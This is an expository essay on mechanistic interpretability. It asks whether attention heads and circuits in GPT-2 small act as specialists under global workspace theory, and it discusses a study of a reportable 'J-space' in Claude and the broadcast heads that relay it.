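Researchers can also get evidence from a transformer that they can't get from a brain. Because a trained model's weights are fixed, they can calculate what a head would write for every token in the vocabulary. This partly addresses the worry about behaviours nobody has studied, but researchers can't work out from the weights alone where the head will attend in every possible text.

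De Wit and Matheson also find takeover itself puzzling. If a brain area changes its function to replace a damaged one, patients should lose whatever that area did before, but they know of hardly any reports of this. If the area had capacity to spare, it is odd that the brain kept tissue that uses so much energy underused. Neither problem arises for the backup heads that closely resemble name movers. These heads already copy names, so they don't have to give up another function to take over, and an idle head uses as much compute as an active one.

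### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"This head is the name mover" can mean that the head copies names, that no other head does, or that it does nothing else. Each claim needs different evidence, and global workspace theory doesn't require all three.

| Claim about a head | Evidence that bears on it | Name movers in GPT-2 small | Does the theory require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the function | Its direct effect, and what it writes for many inputs | True | Yes |
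| It alone has the function | What other heads do, before and after its removal | False | No |
| It has only that function | Its weights, and its behaviour on varied text | Probably false | Only roughly, since the function must be narrow |

Self-repair bears mainly on whether a head alone has its function. It is therefore strong evidence against a claim that the theory doesn't make.

The claim that a head has only one function deserves more attention than it has received in this dispute. If the name movers did dozens of unrelated jobs in ordinary text, they would be generalists, even if no other head could replace them. Judging by their weights, they could do much besides copying names, but it is unclear how often they do. These other abilities are a bigger worry for the view that heads are specialists than the backups are.

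### The case for circuits

Perhaps heads are the wrong unit. The Mary-and-John circuit, with its 26 heads, does far more than any one of them, which suggests this argument:

1. A specialist does a substantial job largely by itself.
2. A single head performs one step and usually needs other heads to make that step useful.
3. A circuit of heads does the whole job of finding the right name.
4. The circuit goes on doing it when backups replace some of its members.
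5. So the specialist is the circuit, and the heads are its parts.

Self-repair is no threat to specialists of this kind. A football team keeps its function when it brings on a substitute.

Parts of the argument are in print, but the conclusion goes further than its likely sources. Butlin and his co-authors suggest that language models may consist of many circuits that vary widely in sophistication and in how closely they are connected, but they offer this as an alternative to modules. According to *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Baars thought that processors could jointly strengthen a signal, and that information stays in the workspace only if a coalition of them responds favourably. Those processors are already specialists, though, and the members of a circuit may not be.

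An example from Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the self-repair study with Rushing and contributed another of the invited commentaries, shows why a specialist might need to include more than heads. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it combines the first name with the surname at "Jordan", and MLP layers retrieve facts they store about him, such as his links to basketball and Chicago. This happens before the model reaches "plays the sport of". Heads then bring the relevant fact to the end of the sentence, where the model needs it. Neither the MLP layers nor the heads could complete the sentence alone, so the specialist here, if there is one, includes both.

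Chandaria and colleagues describe a study of several families of models by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, which found that heads in the middle layers jointly carried information that could not be attributed to them separately. Heads near the input and output carried overlapping information. This pattern was absent before training, and disabling the middle group did disproportionate damage. A single head in the middle layers may well be too small a unit to count as a specialist. The overlap near the output would fit GPT-2 small, where the name movers and all their backups are in the last quarter of the layers.

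The best reply to the case for circuits is that circuits have no clear boundaries. Even Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads proved incomplete, and heads can belong to several circuits. Researchers also draw a circuit around a task they have chosen, as De Wit and Matheson would expect. In their example, the relevant part is the whole hand when explaining a high five, but sections of the fingers when explaining how someone feels a soft fabric. They also cite brain-imaging research in which the boundaries between functional areas shifted with what the participants were doing.

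If a specialist is defined as whatever does a job, every model that can do the job has a specialist for it, and no experiment could show otherwise. A circuit should therefore count as a specialist only if its members depend on one another more than on the rest of the model, and if removing all of them leaves unrelated abilities largely intact. The eleven name-copying heads come fairly close to meeting the second requirement, but nobody has shown that the whole circuit meets both.

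Circuits of features avoid the problem of heads with several jobs. Features are directions in the residual stream that represent particular concepts. But as Gurnee and colleagues explain, existing methods usually trace how features affect one another on a single prompt. The resulting diagram explains one prediction. A specialist would have to be a lasting part of the model, so researchers would need to find the same circuit on many different prompts.

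### The workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues approached the question from the other end, by looking for a workspace instead of specialists. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it isn't about to say them. For each layer they calculated

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how a small change in the first affects the second. They averaged it over positions in a thousand prompts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies and not the needs of one text. Combined with the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, $J_{\ell}$ gives one direction for each token. Pushing the stream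 in that direction makes the model more likely to say the token at some point. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

The J-space matters for reasoning as well as speech. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with the direction for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps made the intended answer the most likely one, rising to 101 at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

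Other processing carried on without the J-space. When the researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, the model identified a Spanish passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. The J-space also has limited room. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at a time, and earlier ones dropped out. This is some evidence of the competition that the residual stream as a whole lacks.

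Gurnee and colleagues report more about the components that distribute the contents of the J-space than about those that supply them. MLPs in the middle layers amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. To find the heads that relay workspace contents, which they call broadcast heads, the researchers ranked the heads in those layers by how strongly and faithfully their weights would copy J-space directions, and took the top 1%. When they removed these heads, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-space stayed in the top 25 in the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they removed random heads. Yet the model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

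These results fit the view that the broadcast heads belong to the workspace, but they can't show whether any single head is replaceable, because the researchers removed all the heads together. Butlin and his co-authors call the evidence about these heads inconclusive because the scores are averages over many directions, which leaves open the possibility that the heads relay only fragments of the J-space or relay it imperfectly.

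Part of a specialist's role is to supply information to the workspace, so specialists ought to show up where information enters it. Gurnee and colleagues say that they haven't identified the mechanism by which a representation enters the J-space, and that the model has no obviously separate input processors.

Dehaene and Naccache's view that training separates encapsulated modules from a workspace therefore looks too strong, because the evidence supports the emergence of a workspace much better than that of modules. The model can still continue a text, classify it or answer simple factual questions when researchers suppress much of the J-space, so a great deal of processing must happen elsewhere. But the experiments don't show whether that processing takes place in many separate specialists or in one tangled network.

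Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three increasingly strong claims about Claude. They find strong evidence for the first, that some of its representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. They see signs, but no proof, of the second, that these representations form a single stream with shared mechanisms. The third is that this stream is a global workspace as the theory describes it, which would require modules. The theory defines global broadcast as sending information to all modules, so without them it isn't clear what broadcast would mean. Chandaria and colleagues also consider the first claim well supported and the other two much less so.

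Nanda takes no position on the comparison with a global workspace and prefers the term "working memory". He reproduced the core findings in the open-weights model Qwen 3.6 27B and offers a reason why shared representations would develop. When many circuits produce or use a concept such as basketball, it is efficient for all of them to represent it in the same way, but a signal that only one circuit produces and only one uses can have a private format.

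This suggests a way to look for the boundaries of specialists, although Nanda doesn't propose it. Signals inside a specialist should mostly be private, and its results should appear in the shared format. In the Mary-and-John task, the inhibition heads send the name movers a signal for the position of the first "John". If that signal stayed out of the J-space while "Mary" entered it, the two groups of heads would look like parts of one specialist. If the signal and "Mary" were both in the J-space, treating each group as a specialist would be more natural.

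So far, the evidence about heads and the evidence about a workspace come from different models. The best-documented heads are in GPT-2 small, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a comparable workspace. Their evidence comes from Claude, whose weights are not public. Qwen 3.6 27B is a better model for studying both. Researchers could remove its name-copying heads, then check whether the name still reaches the J-space and, if so, which heads put it there.
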